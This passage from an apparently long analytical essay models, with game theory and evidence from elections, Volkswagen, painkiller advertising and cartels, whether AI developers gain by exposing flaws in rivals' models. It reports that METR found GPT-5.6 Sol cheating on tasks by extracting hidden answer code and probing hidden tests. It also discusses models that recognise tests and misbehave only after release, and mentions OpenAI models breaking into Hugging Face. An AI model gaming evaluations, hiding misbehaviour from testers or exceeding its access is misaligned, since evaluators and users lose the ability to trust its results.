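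Two-candidate races may differ from larger ones in other ways. The gap in attacks was 23 percentage points before any adjustment and about 25 after Gandhi and colleagues adjusted for incumbency, party, the time left before the vote and some other factors. The gap was smaller when they counted every name on the ballot. When they compared races with similar winning margins, two-candidate races had only about 10% more negativity. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly secure, but estimates of its size vary with the method.

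Another explanation, which matters for AI developers, is that politicians in a crowded primary may hold back to avoid making enemies throughout their own party. That would be a truce rather than free-riding. Gandhi and colleagues tried to distinguish the two by looking at what happened after the first attack, when any truce had already broken down. The opponent hit back 51% of the time in two-candidate races, but in three-candidate races at least one of the two other candidates did so only 21% of the time.

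That favours free-riding, but not decisively, because one attack may not end a truce among three people, and the candidate nobody attacked had nothing to retaliate for.

Galasso, Nannicini and Nunnari, in *Positive Spillovers from Negative Campaigning*, have better evidence on the bystander's gain, because they ran an experiment during a real election. (Like Gandhi and colleagues, they call this gain a "spillover", which means the opposite here.) In the 2015 race for mayor of Cava de' Tirreni, a town in southern Italy, the incumbent faced two main challengers. Volunteers for one challenger took a positive message to a third of the town's 55 precincts and an attack on the incumbent to another third. The rest received neither, as a comparison. The attack increased the vote share of the other challenger, who had no part in it, by 3.7 percentage points.

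The researchers also ran an online survey in which respondents watched a video from each candidate in an invented election. The candidates had no ideological differences. When one challenger's video attacked the incumbent, the uninvolved challenger gained 17.1 points. The attacker lost a good deal of support, while the incumbent lost very little. Respondents thought the attacker was less cooperative, less likely to lead a successful government and more extreme.

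The formula has no term for this backlash. Adding one would make little difference with two developers, because exposing the rival would still be worthwhile unless the backlash exceeded 30. With three developers, a backlash of 7.5 would cancel the gain. But a developer that publishes a successful attack on a rival's model may suffer less backlash than a challenger who criticizes a mayor, and do more damage to its target, because a software engineer can rerun the attack, while a voter can easily dismiss the criticism as opinion.

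Elections also have no real equivalent of spillover in the sense used here, because someone wins even if voters come to despise every candidate. Elections are therefore good evidence about how rivals share gains, but they provide little evidence about whether exposure shrinks a market.

### What Volkswagen did to other German carmakers

In 2015, US regulators accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests. *Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2023) found that the scandal badly damaged other German carmakers, even though they might have expected to gain some of Volkswagen's customers.

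Bachmann and colleagues combined difference-in-differences with demand estimation. The first method compares the change in one group's sales with the change in another's over the same period, which cancels out anything that affects both equally. The second uses buyers' choices to work out how much they value different cars. The researchers estimated that the spillover lowered the value buyers placed on other German manufacturers' vehicles by an average of $2,057 per vehicle, and reduced those manufacturers' annual sales by 34.6%.

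If a sales loss of about 35% meant a loss of 35 in the example, instead of 10, the exposer would gain only 5 with two developers, compared with 30 before. With three developers, it would lose 17.5. Spillover this large would be enough to explain why rivals stay silent, almost regardless of how many there are.

Spillover is likely to be smaller in AI. Volkswagen had deceived its customers and regulators for years. People are unlikely to be as shocked to learn that a chatbot will explain how to make drugs if asked in the past tense, particularly now that they have read many similar stories. Proof that a developer had hidden a dangerous flaw would be a closer comparison. We also can't infer the typical size of spillover from a single scandal, and researchers are more likely to study a famous scandal than one that buyers ignored.

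The damage also spread to other German companies, because buyers associated them with Volkswagen. It is unclear which companies AI customers would group together. After a failure, they might distrust all frontier models, only American ones, or only agents that can act without supervision. A developer that customers place outside the affected group would escape much of the spillover. If buyers thought of Chinese models as a separate product, for instance, a Chinese developer could expose an American one with little damage to its own reputation.

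### Would customers leave?

An AI customer can usually leave more easily than a car owner. Anthropic described its business in an October 2026 filing, which US law requires before a company first sells shares to the public. Most of its revenue depends on how much customers use its models, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, so a customer can move half of its work to another model without cancelling anything. The large cloud companies that supply Anthropic's computing also sell their own models, and Anthropic warns in the filing that they could favour those in pricing and placement.

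Many of Anthropic's infrastructure costs are fixed, so a lost sale comes largely out of profit. A developer with revenue of 300 and fixed costs of 200 earns 100. A 20% fall in revenue would reduce its earnings by 60, the same amount the target loses from exposure in the example. A loss that large relative to earnings may therefore require only one customer in five to leave. For the same reason, new customers are very profitable for a rival with idle computing capacity, though a rival short of chips would have to turn some of them away.

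Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.8 billion, which the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers disappointing by the company's standards. He blames unpopular models and the strength of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, though he mentions that some people blame the season. If he is right, customers switch developers quickly when a rival's model works better. It is much less clear whether they leave because of safety flaws.

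But in that same quarter, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. If safety failures drove many customers away, Anthropic should have been among the main beneficiaries, yet thezvi describes Anthropic as struggling relative to OpenAI. The comparison is crude, since OpenAI was launching a strong model at the time and might have grown even faster without the scandal. Still, it is some reason to doubt that a far less dramatic finding, such as a new jailbreak, would move 45% of a developer's earnings to its rivals.

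Whether exposure pays probably depends a great deal on the kind of flaw. A company that runs its customer service on a model will worry if a rival developer shows that strangers can extract passwords from it. The company has less reason to switch if it learns that the model gives terrorists too much help, since the harm would fall mostly on other people. Yet evidence that a model helps with biological weapons is more likely to bring new rules for the whole industry. For a flaw like that, diversion might be 10 and spillover 20, and the exposer would lose 15 even with only one rival. Commercial exposure may therefore work best for flaws that hurt paying customers, and worst for the public dangers that most worry people like Musk and Amodei.

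### Would one developer's failure hurt the rest?

Anthropic thinks an incident at another developer could hurt it too. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes the company's filing as warning that a serious incident involving "any frontier AI" could damage the industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, even if Anthropic's own models had caused no harm. A developer is unlikely to come much closer than this to writing down S.

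However, the warning doesn't measure spillover. Companies preparing to sell shares list almost everything that might go wrong, partly to protect themselves if it does. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies such offerings, makes this point about the length of these lists in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic was also writing about incidents that cause harm, whereas a rival could publish a flaw before anyone exploits it. That could reduce spillover in the long run, if it prevents a disaster that would have hurt every developer. A one-round game leaves out that benefit, and the exposer would share it with all its rivals anyway.

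New rules will also hurt some developers more than others. A company that already does expensive safety testing may welcome a law that forces its competitors to do the same, because the law raises their costs more than its own. S would be smaller for that company, and could be negative. The most careful developer might therefore be tempted to expose the least careful one, since it would gain from the regulation as well as from the diverted customers. But it would have to be confident about what legislators would do, and they might respond with rules that cost it just as much as its competitors.

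### What changes when developers sell shares?

CBS News reports that investors were expected to value Anthropic at more than $1 trillion. At that valuation, news that lowers its expected future profits by 1% would reduce shareholders' wealth by about $10 billion, far more than any plausible cost, C, of testing a rival's model. As the companies grow, C matters less, and the decision depends mainly on whether the exposer's share of the diversion is larger than its spillover loss.

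Suppose every business gain and loss in the example grows tenfold while testing still costs 5. With five developers, the exposer now receives 112.5 and loses 100 to spillover, so it gains 7.5 after testing costs. Exposure becomes profitable once the stakes have grown more than fourfold. With nine developers, the exposer's share of the diversion is smaller than its spillover loss, so higher stakes only increase its net loss. Whether a boom in AI shares encourages exposure could therefore depend on quite small differences in the number of close rivals.

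On balance, research on contests suggests that rivals attack each other more as the stakes rise. Amegashie cites several laboratory experiments in which people sabotaged one another more when the gap between the winner's and losers' prizes widened. Spanish footballers also committed more fouls after the league raised the reward for a win from two points to three. But a football club does not lose supporters because another club plays badly, so these studies leave out the spillover from a rival's failure, which in AI grows with the prize.

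A developer about to sell shares has a particular reason not to expose a rival, because bad news about the industry could lower the price at which it sells. It is also especially vulnerable to being exposed itself. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic has warned that slower growth could strain its finances and, given its long-term spending commitments, increase the risk that it defaults on its financing. The damage from exposure might therefore be modest up to a point and then become severe.

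A developer can also lose money by exposing a rival that is its customer. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing from Musk's AI company, named SpaceXAI in the filing, in a deal that runs into 2029. Payments should reach about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available. If SpaceXAI exposed a flaw in Claude and Anthropic lost enough business to miss its payments, SpaceXAI could lose more as a supplier than it gained as a competitor. The formula would need to subtract this loss separately, including for Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which also sell computing to Anthropic.

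A developer may not decide on profit alone. According to thezvi, a special class of share lets Anthropic's founders keep control after the listing, so outside shareholders could not easily stop them from exposing a rival at a loss. The loss in the five-developer example is only 3.75, which an owner who cared even a little about public safety might accept. However, thezvi also interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow its development unless the rest of the industry does the same. Exposing a rival would similarly leave Anthropic to bear a loss alone while its competitors got part of the benefit.

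## When should anyone believe a developer's claim about a rival's model?

In the worked example so far, the public believes whatever an exposer publishes. But customers know that the exposer sells a competing model. If they ignore its accusation, none of them switch, and the exposer loses the 5 it spent on testing. Whether exposure is profitable therefore depends partly on what the exposer can prove to people who have good reason to distrust it.

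### What buyers can infer from silence

Buyers can sometimes learn the truth from a seller who would prefer to hide it. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) analyses a salesman who can withhold facts about his product but can't misstate them, because the buyer can check them in a demonstration or the law punishes false claims.

Suppose five developers' models score 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 on a safety test, where higher is safer, and each developer can publish its score or say nothing. If all five say nothing, buyers assume that each model scores the average, 60. The developers with 80 and 100 do better by publishing. Buyers then infer that the remaining three models average 40, so the developer with 60 publishes too. The remaining two average 30, so the developer with 40 publishes. Only the developer with 20 stays silent, and buyers can deduce its score.

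In Milgrom's general proof, a seller never chooses a report that makes buyers think less of the product than the full facts would, because it could publish the full facts instead. Buyers who understand sellers' motives are right on average, so they can't overrate some products without underrating others. Since they never underrate any, their estimates always match the facts. Milgrom credits essentially the same argument to Sanford Grossman, who published his version in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981).

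The result depends on buyers being able to tell when a seller is holding something back, which is close to impossible with a developer that may have run thousands of tests. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* shows that when tests are sometimes inconclusive, a seller with bad results says nothing, and buyers can't distinguish that seller from one with no results.

Missing results for a rival's model are just as hard to interpret. Anthropic's 2025 report left out o3-pro for technical reasons, but the results would also be missing if Anthropic had tested the model, found nothing wrong and dropped them.

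If a developer has tested a rival's model and would profit from publishing a flaw, its silence is evidence that it found none. Both conditions could easily hold with two developers. With five, a developer that exposes a flaw loses 3.75 even when everyone believes its claim, so its silence should not reassure anyone, because it would also keep quiet about a serious flaw.

### Hearing from both sides

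Courts deal with biased parties by letting each side answer the other. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Paul Milgrom and John Roberts found that competition between informants can protect a naive or poorly informed decision-maker if the informants' interests are sufficiently opposed, though competition alone is not generally enough. When their interests are that opposed, if one side's evidence would leave the decision-maker mistaken, the other side gains by correcting the mistake.

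Developers' interests are opposed in this way when only one model has the flaw. If every model has it, all the developers would prefer that nobody heard about it. Rivals also can't correct claims about things they can't see, such as an incident in a developer's own training runs.

*Advocates* (1999), by Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole, argues that two opposing advocates will look harder for evidence than one investigator covering both sides. Suppose an employer can't observe an investigator's effort and can reward her only according to its final decision. If she finds good evidence both for and against a proposal, the two cancel out and the decision stays where it started, so once she has found one, she has little reason to look for the other. Two advocates, each rewarded if their own side wins, will both keep looking, but each may hide evidence that helps the other side.

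This is a reasonable argument for using competitors as testers, since the accused developer has the money and motive to defend itself. But the argument holds only if the competitor profits from winning, which raises the problem of the five-developer market again.

Both theories also assume that other people can check the evidence. They can usually check a published jailbreak by trying it. A claim that a model deceives its users in 3% of conversations is much harder to check, because the figure depends on which conversations the tester invented and how it graded them.

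### How often would a published flaw be real?

Even an honest rival will sometimes be wrong. Suppose 30% of models have a certain flaw. A rival's test detects it in 80% of the models that have it, but also wrongly reports it in 20% of the models that don't. The rival publishes only positive results.

Out of 100 models, 30 have the flaw and the test catches 24 of them. The other 70 are sound, but the test flags 14 of those as well. The rival therefore publishes 38 accusations, of which 24, or about 63%, are true. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

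P(flaw, given a positive result) = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.63

If an independent tester repeats each positive test with the same error rates, it will confirm about 19 of the 24 true accusations and about 3 of the 14 false ones, so a confirmed flaw is real in about 87% of cases. A negative second result cancels the first, and the probability that the flaw is real returns to 30%.

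The second tester's mistakes must be independent of the first's. A second tester that uses the same questions and the same faulty grading software may repeat the first one's error. If its results would always match the first tester's, its confirmation adds nothing and the probability stays at 63%.

The 63% still holds if a rival publishes only positive results, because it already describes only the models that failed. It no longer holds if the rival tries several versions of a test and reports only a version the model failed. With five independent versions, a sound model has a 67% chance of failing at least one, and a flawed model is almost certain to, so the resulting accusation is true only 39% of the time. Readers can't distinguish it from an accusation based on a single test.

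These probabilities change the exposer's payoff. Customers already allow for a 30% chance of a flaw, so assume that diversion and spillover are proportional to how far the news moves them from 30% towards certainty. A single positive result moves them 47% of the way, so both effects are 47% of their size in the original example, while testing and publishing still cost 5.

| What readers know | Chance that the flaw is real | Exposer's net gain, two developers | Exposer's net gain, three developers |
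|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusive proof | 100% | 30 | 7.5 |
| One positive result, independently confirmed | 87% | 23.6 | 5.2 |
| One positive result | 63% | 11.6 | 0.9 |
| A positive result picked from five versions | 39% | −0.5 | −3.4 |
| One positive result, then a negative replication | 30% | −5 | −5 |

With three developers, an unconfirmed accusation barely covers its costs. If the public suspects that the accuser tried five versions of its test, the accuser loses money even with two developers. The same suspicion hurts an honest accuser that ran only one test, unless it can prove this, for example by announcing the test before running it.

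A developer that has privately checked its finding several times should welcome a replication, because it will probably confirm the finding and attract more customers, while a developer that doubts its finding would prefer that nobody try. A developer's willingness to share its prompts and grading software is therefore some evidence for its claim.

### One model, several scores

The example gives the test fixed error rates. In practice, a result can depend heavily on choices that most readers never hear about.

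METR (2026), a third-party evaluator, ran into this in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It wanted to measure the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. But the model often cheated. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. On another, it used its intermediate submissions to get information about the hidden tests used to grade its work.

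METR's usual method, which counts cheating as failure, gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, but left so little data on long tasks that the 95% confidence interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It also thought the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks could affect how often a model cheats.

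A rival could use these figures to make opposite accusations. It could call GPT-5.6 Sol mediocre by quoting the time horizon of 11.3 hours, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, or call it dangerously capable by quoting the 270 hours. METR concluded from other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and from the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. The high rate of cheating is a more solid finding than any of the time horizons. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic software.

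The software around a model, called a harness, can matter just as much. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model must work out without instructions. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a best score of 62.7% with the organisation's standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model writes. Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7% with the second harness, far above its best result with the standard harness at the maximum setting.

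ARC Prize now publishes both scores because the one from the standard harness shows how models compare under the same minimal conditions, while the other shows how well a model does with the features its developer built for it.

OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) points out that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of a long game. Changing both settings raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. An accused developer could answer a safety finding in much the same way, and it might well be right. OpenAI's customers use its models with the changed settings, but ARC Prize had a sensible reason to give every model the same plain interface, so OpenAI's reply doesn't show that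 the original test was unfair.

OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, then opened with the 99.9% score. News outlets compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it made the same comparison. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a large improvement over Sol. Both models were OpenAI's, but a developer could use the same method to embarrass a competitor, testing its own model on a favourable harness and the competitor's on the standard one while publishing only accurate numbers.

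### Searching harder in a rival's model

A developer can also bias a comparison by testing its rival's model more than its own, even if the set-up is the same. Suppose two models are equally flawed, and each attempt to trigger the flaw has a 1% chance of working. A developer makes 50 attempts on its own model and 500 on its rival's. It has about a 61% chance of finding nothing in its own model and a better than 99% chance of finding the flaw in the rival's. It could then truthfully say that it had found the flaw only in the rival's model.

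If a developer reports only that it found five failures in a rival's model and none in its own, outsiders can't tell whether the models differ or the developer searched the rival's model ten times as hard. Knowing the number of attempts on each model would help a great deal. Five failures in 500 attempts on the rival's model and none in 50 on the developer's own would not show that the rival's model is worse.

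A lopsided result can also arise without any intent to mislead. Developers often fix the failures that their own tests reveal, so their models should do better on those tests than a competitor's model, which has not had those fixes. In 2025, Bowman and colleagues did not attempt precise comparisons, citing Anthropic's greater access to its own models and its experience with them.

Readers' limited attention makes selective reporting even easier. In another version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can absorb only a few of the available facts, and the salesman presents the most favourable ones. A careful buyer then assumes that the rest are no better than the worst fact presented. A careful reader of a hostile report would likewise assume that the unreported results are less damaging than the published ones. But the reader usually doesn't know how many tests the accuser ran, whereas Milgrom's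 buyer knows how many facts there are.

A developer's clean report on its own model has a different weakness, which is that the model may have behaved well only because it recognised the tests. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, imagine a model that is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned and that passes 1,000 tests. If a misaligned model misbehaved in a random 1% of tasks, passing all the tests would cut the odds of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000. If a misaligned model instead recognised every test and misbehaved only after release, the 1,000 passes would leave the odds unchanged.

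A model may pass a test because it recognises that it is being tested, and METR has seen GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its working environment. A recorded example of bad behaviour is therefore harder to dismiss than a long list of passes, even when the recording comes from a rival that stands to gain from it. It still isn't conclusive, because a model that recognises an artificial scenario may be acting the way the scenario seems to call for.

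### What attack advertising did to painkiller brands

Brands sometimes find it worthwhile to run advertisements attacking a competitor, even though every viewer knows who paid for them. Anderson, Ciliberto and colleagues (2015) studied American television advertising for non-prescription painkillers from 2001 to 2005 in *Push-Me Pull-You*. One of the researchers watched more than 4,000 advertisements and recorded which brands each named. The six brands in the study spent about $483 million on comparative advertisements, roughly two-thirds of it on attacking Tylenol, the market leader.

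The researchers estimated that each additional dollar Advil spent attacking Tylenol cost Tylenol $1.91 in profit, returned about $1 to Advil, and earned 9 cents for Bayer, which had no part in the attack. They inferred these figures from the brands' spending, not from watching customers switch, by assuming that each brand kept advertising until another dollar brought in only a dollar. If the marketing departments misjudged that point, the estimates are wrong.

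Tylenol's competitors also picked up few of its lost customers. About 12 in every 100 went to Advil, Aleve or Bayer, the three rivals for which the researchers had an estimate. The rest bought something else, including shops' own brands, or nothing. In the two-developer example, the rival gains 45 of the 60 that the target loses. If it gained only 12% of the 60, it would lose about 8 by exposing the target, even if everyone believed the accusation. Frontier AI has fewer close substitutes than Tylenol does, but free open-weight models could also take some of the target's lost customers, as shops' own brands did.

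Anderson and colleagues then simulated a ban on comparative advertising. Prices and sales hardly changed, total advertising fell, and every brand's profit rose, Tylenol's by nearly $2 million a month. They compare the brands' situation to a prisoner's dilemma, which also arose in the two-developer example. But their calculation leaves out whatever buyers learned from the advertisements, and with AI safety, such information might be the main benefit.

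American viewers also had some legal protection against invented claims. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, encourages comparative advertising if it is truthful and the advertiser can back it up. A competitor can also sue the advertiser itself under the Lanham Act, a federal law that covers false or misleading statements of fact about its products in commercial advertising, and ask for damages and an order to stop. If an advertisement says that tests prove something, the competitor can win by showing that the tests don't prove it. A developer could therefore challenge its accuser's test harness without having to prove that its own model is safe.

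The law protects research from lawsuits more than it protects advertising. In *ONY v. Cornerstone Therapeutics* (2013), a federal appeals court ruled against a drug company that had sued over a journal article favouring a competitor's treatment for premature babies. The company complained that the article left out relevant data, but the court held that conclusions drawn from genuine data on a disputed scientific question were closer to opinion than to a false statement of fact. A safety report on a developer's own website falls between a journal article and an advertisement, and it is unclear how a court would treat it.

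European Union law also permits comparative advertising, but only if it objectively compares relevant, verifiable features and does not denigrate the competitor.

Under the Lanham Act, an advertiser can be liable for a false claim that it sincerely believed. A rival that ran its test honestly but advertised one of the 14 false alarms in the example could therefore lose in court, so it has good reason to have someone else repeat the test first.

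## What keeps developers silent about each other, and what breaks the silence?

In a single round of the example, two developers expose each other and each earns 70, although each would earn 100 if both kept quiet. Real developers release several models a year, so a company that exposes a rival in spring can expect the rival to expose it in return by summer. That expectation may keep both silent.

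### The threat behind the silence

Suppose A and B face the same choice with every release and always have a real flaw to publish. Each stays silent as long as the other does, but after the first exposure they expose each other in every later round. Whether this threat keeps them silent depends on the discount factor, δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that a developer gives to the next round's profit relative to this round's. Profit two rounds away has weight δ², and so on.

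If A stays silent forever, its profits are worth:

100 + 100δ + 100δ² + … = 100/(1 − δ)

If A exposes B now, it earns 130 once and 70 in every later round:

130 + 70δ + 70δ² + … = 130 + 70δ/(1 − δ)

Silence is at least as profitable when 100 ≥ 130(1 − δ) + 70δ, which gives:

δ ≥ (130 − 100)/(130 − 70) = 0.5

A gains 30 today by exposing B, but loses 30 in every later round. When δ is 0.5, the weights on those later rounds (0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on) add up to 1, so the discounted losses total 30 and cancel the gain.

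This condition is easy to meet. If a company has four releases a year, the threat works unless the company values a dollar of next year's profit at less than about 6 cents. But patience only makes silence possible and does not guarantee it. If each developer expects the other to publish in every round whatever happens, each does best by publishing too, so constant exposure is also an equilibrium at any discount factor.

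The threshold of 0.5 is also the exposer's net gain divided by the target's loss, 30/60. If spillover were 35 instead of 10, the gain would be only 5 and the threshold would fall to 0.08. The losses of other German carmakers after the Volkswagen scandal might suggest spillover that large. If business gains and losses were ten times larger but testing still cost 5, the threshold would rise to 0.575. With five developers in the example, free-riding keeps everyone quiet even without a threat, so the threat matters most between two or three close rivals.

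Game theorists usually call the silent choice in a game like this "cooperation", which is misleading here because developers who cooperate with each other may be concealing problems from the public. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives AI models invented dilemmas and counts how often they choose what is best for the players' combined payoff. By that standard, the developers should stay silent, since they earn 200 together when both are silent and 140 when both publish. But the standard leaves out everyone else. If an exposure spares other people more harm than the 30 that the two companies lose from it, society is better off when the developers refuse to cooperate.

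### When the race may end soon

The threat of retaliation works only if there are later rounds in which to carry it out. If both developers knew which release would be their last, neither would have anything to fear from exposing the other in that round. Exposure in the last round would then be certain, so it couldn't serve as punishment for exposure in the round before. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

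Nobody knows when or whether the AI race will end, but a developer might think it will end soon because one company is about to get too far ahead to catch, or because a government is about to take control of the most powerful models. Suppose the developer gives the next round's profit a weight of 0.9 if the race continues, but the race has a probability h of ending first. Its effective discount factor is then 0.9 × (1 − h), which falls below 0.5 once h exceeds about 44%.

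A 44% risk per round is very high, and would give the race less than a one in ten chance of lasting four more releases. So a belief that the next release or two will decide the race could break the silence, but worries about the distant future won't. Only one developer has to believe this, because a rival that suspects it does has a reason to publish first.

The calculation also assumes that exposure doesn't affect who wins. If a well-timed exposure could delay a rival's decisive model, the gain from publishing would be much larger than 30, and developers could break their silence at a lower h.

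### Blaming the wrong company

So far we have assumed that each developer knows exactly what the other did. Suppose instead that a university publishes a flaw in A's model, and A wrongly concludes that B was behind it. A retaliates by publishing flaws in B's model, B does the same to A, and the silence ends even though neither developer meant to end it.

Let e be the chance that retaliation starts by mistake in a round when neither developer has exposed the other. Let a be the chance that retaliation follows when one of them really has. Each round of silence is worth 30 more to a developer than a round of mutual exposure, but silence now survives to the next round only with probability 1 − e. The total advantage of being at peace is therefore:

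X = 30/(1 − δ(1 − e))

A developer that exposes its rival gains 30 at once. In return, it raises the chance of losing that peace from e to a, at an expected cost of δ(a − e)X. Silence holds if this cost is at least 30, which simplifies to:

δ ≥ 1/(1 + a − 2e)

(The direct damage from the university's report drops out, because A suffers it whether or not the developers are at peace.)

With certain detection and no mistakes, a is 1 and e is 0, so the threshold is the original 0.5. If a developer wrongly blames its rival for an exposure in 20% of rounds, the threshold rises to 1/(2 − 0.4) = 0.625. The false-alarm rate counts twice because false alarms make mutual silence less valuable and also give an innocent developer less reason to stay innocent, since its rival may blame it even if it forgoes the 30.

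Most companies could still meet a threshold of 0.625, but the silence won't last. With a 20% chance of a mistake in each round, the first mistake comes after five rounds on average, and under this rule the developers then expose each other forever. A more forgiving rule would avoid this permanent exposure.

*A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (Friedman, 1971) describes essentially the version without mistakes, for firms that agree to restrict output and keep prices high. If the price drops, the firms infer that someone has cheated and permanently return to competing. If they value future profits enough, nobody cheats, so the threat is never carried out. This makes a successful cartel hard to detect, because an outsider sees no price war and can't easily tell why.

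*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models firms that see the market price but not each other's output, so a low price may mean that a rival cheated by producing more than agreed, or only that customers bought less. When the price falls below an agreed trigger, every firm competes for a fixed period before returning to the restricted output. Price wars therefore break out from time to time even though no firm has cheated. The firms know this, because they can all work out that cheating would have been unprofitable, but they still fight because cheating would become profitable if they ignored low prices.

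For AI, this means two developers could attack each other after an anonymous report even if each was fairly sure the other wasn't involved. If one let the report pass, the other would learn that it could safely pay for the next one.

Green and Porter's model assumes a stable industry, whereas AI companies keep changing products and gaining or losing ground. The firms in it also all sell the same product at the same price, so they can't punish one cheat without punishing everyone. An AI developer can retaliate against only the rival it suspects by exposing that company's AI model, which makes the threat more precise if it suspects the right one.

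### Paying someone else to publish

A developer that wants a rival exposed can quietly support an evaluator instead of publishing a report under its own name. The rival would see the published flaw but wouldn't know who had prompted the work.

Cartels have the same weakness. Green and Porter credit this idea to George Stigler, who thought "secret price cutting" was the greatest obstacle to collusion in an industry that new firms can't enter. A cartel member offers a large customer a private discount, and the others notice only that they are losing business. Hidden sponsorship is like a secret discount, because the developer that uses it gains the rival's customers and may escape punishment.

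If the victim traces a sponsored exposure to its sponsor only half the time, and false alarms still occur in 20% of rounds, the threshold becomes 1/(1 + 0.5 − 0.4), or about 0.91. A developer that gives the next round a weight of 0.9 would fall below that threshold and sponsor an exposure, even if it were certain the race would continue.

| What happens after an exposure | a | e | Discount factor needed for silence | Highest chance of the race ending each round that silence survives, if the next round's weight is otherwise 0.9 |
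|---|---|---|---|---|
| The victim always identifies the exposer | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 44% |
| The same, with false alarms in 20% of rounds | 1 | 0.2 | 0.625 | 31% |
| The victim traces half of sponsored exposures | 0.5 | 0 | 0.67 | 26% |
| The same, with false alarms in 20% of rounds | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.91 | Silence fails even with no chance of an ending |

With these payoffs, no amount of patience is enough unless a is more than twice e. A developer can't use the threat of retaliation to prevent a rival's hidden campaign if it can't distinguish that campaign from ordinary research.

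The developer could retaliate after every damaging report, whoever wrote it. Every sponsor would then be punished, so a would be 1, but e would equal the share of rounds in which outsiders publish a damaging report on their own. Once they did so in half of all rounds, the threshold would reach 1 and silence would fail. If the developer instead ignored every unsigned report, its rival could sponsor as many as it liked. Frequent independent findings therefore make silence harder to maintain, even if no developer pays for them.

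Three developers should find it easier to stay silent than two, as long as each knows who broke the silence. An exposer gains only 7.5, and if the developers then expose one another in a circle, each earns 60 per round instead of 100. A discount factor of 0.16 would be enough to deter the first exposure. But if the report is anonymous, the victim has two suspects and may retaliate against the innocent one.

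Secret sponsorship also has drawbacks. Readers who suspect that a rival paid for a report will trust it less, and a sponsor whose role is discovered looks worse than one that signed its name. A rule requiring evaluators to disclose their funders would help those readers, but it would also help the victim identify the sponsor. In the example, if disclosure raised the chance of tracing a sponsor from 50% to 100%, the threshold would fall from 0.91 to 0.625, and silence would become much easier to keep. This is an argument against disclosure, but not a decisive one, since an accusation that nobody believes does little good.

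### Developers with little to lose

The two developers in the example are the same size, so each can hurt the other equally. A newcomer with a tenth of their sales earns 10 per round and, if exposure takes the same share of its business, can lose only 6. If it picks up 12 of the 45 in business that leaves an exposed market leader, it gains 6 in that round after losing 1 to spillover and spending 5 on testing. If it picks up more than 12, it gains more from attacking in each round than it loses when the leader retaliates, so no discount factor is high enough to keep it silent.

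The leader's threat isn't very convincing either. Exposing the newcomer would move at most 4.5 of the newcomer's business to other companies and would cost the leader 5, so the leader would lose money by retaliating, at least in that round. A company in fourth or fifth place is in a similar but milder position. The main doubt is whether the newcomer would win those 12, because customers who leave one leading developer may go straight to another, and they may not trust an accusation from a company they have barely heard of.

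Developers that release their models' weights are harder to threaten for another reason. They can't cut off outside testers, so their models' flaws may well come out even if they keep quiet about other developers' models, and a threat to expose those flaws then has little force. They also lose less when people stop using free copies, though they can't recall a copy that turns out to be dangerous. A company that earns its money by hosting its model for businesses would still have a good deal to lose.

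Business ties have the opposite effect. Suppose A sells computing to B and earns an extra 15 per round from the contract, which would end if the two began exposing each other. Silence is then worth 115 per round to A. If A would lose the contract only from the next round, its threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.4. If A would lose the contract immediately, it would gain only 15 from the first exposure, and its threshold would fall to 0.25.

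Owning shares in a rival has much the same effect. Exposing the rival would gain a developer 30 but reduce the rival's profit by 60, so a developer that owned 15% of the rival would lose 9 of its gain, and one that owned half would lose all of it.

Anthropic has ties of this kind through its computing contracts with SpaceXAI and the large cloud companies. A multi-year contract also makes a threat more effective, because the two sides will deal with each other for longer. These ties could therefore keep some of the best-equipped testers quiet and leave the exposing to a newcomer that gets no special terms from any supplier.

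### What the carmakers agreed

Companies sometimes explicitly agree to stay silent. European carmakers have twice agreed not to compete on environmental qualities that customers might have cared about, though there is no known case of rivals agreeing to hide each other's flaws.

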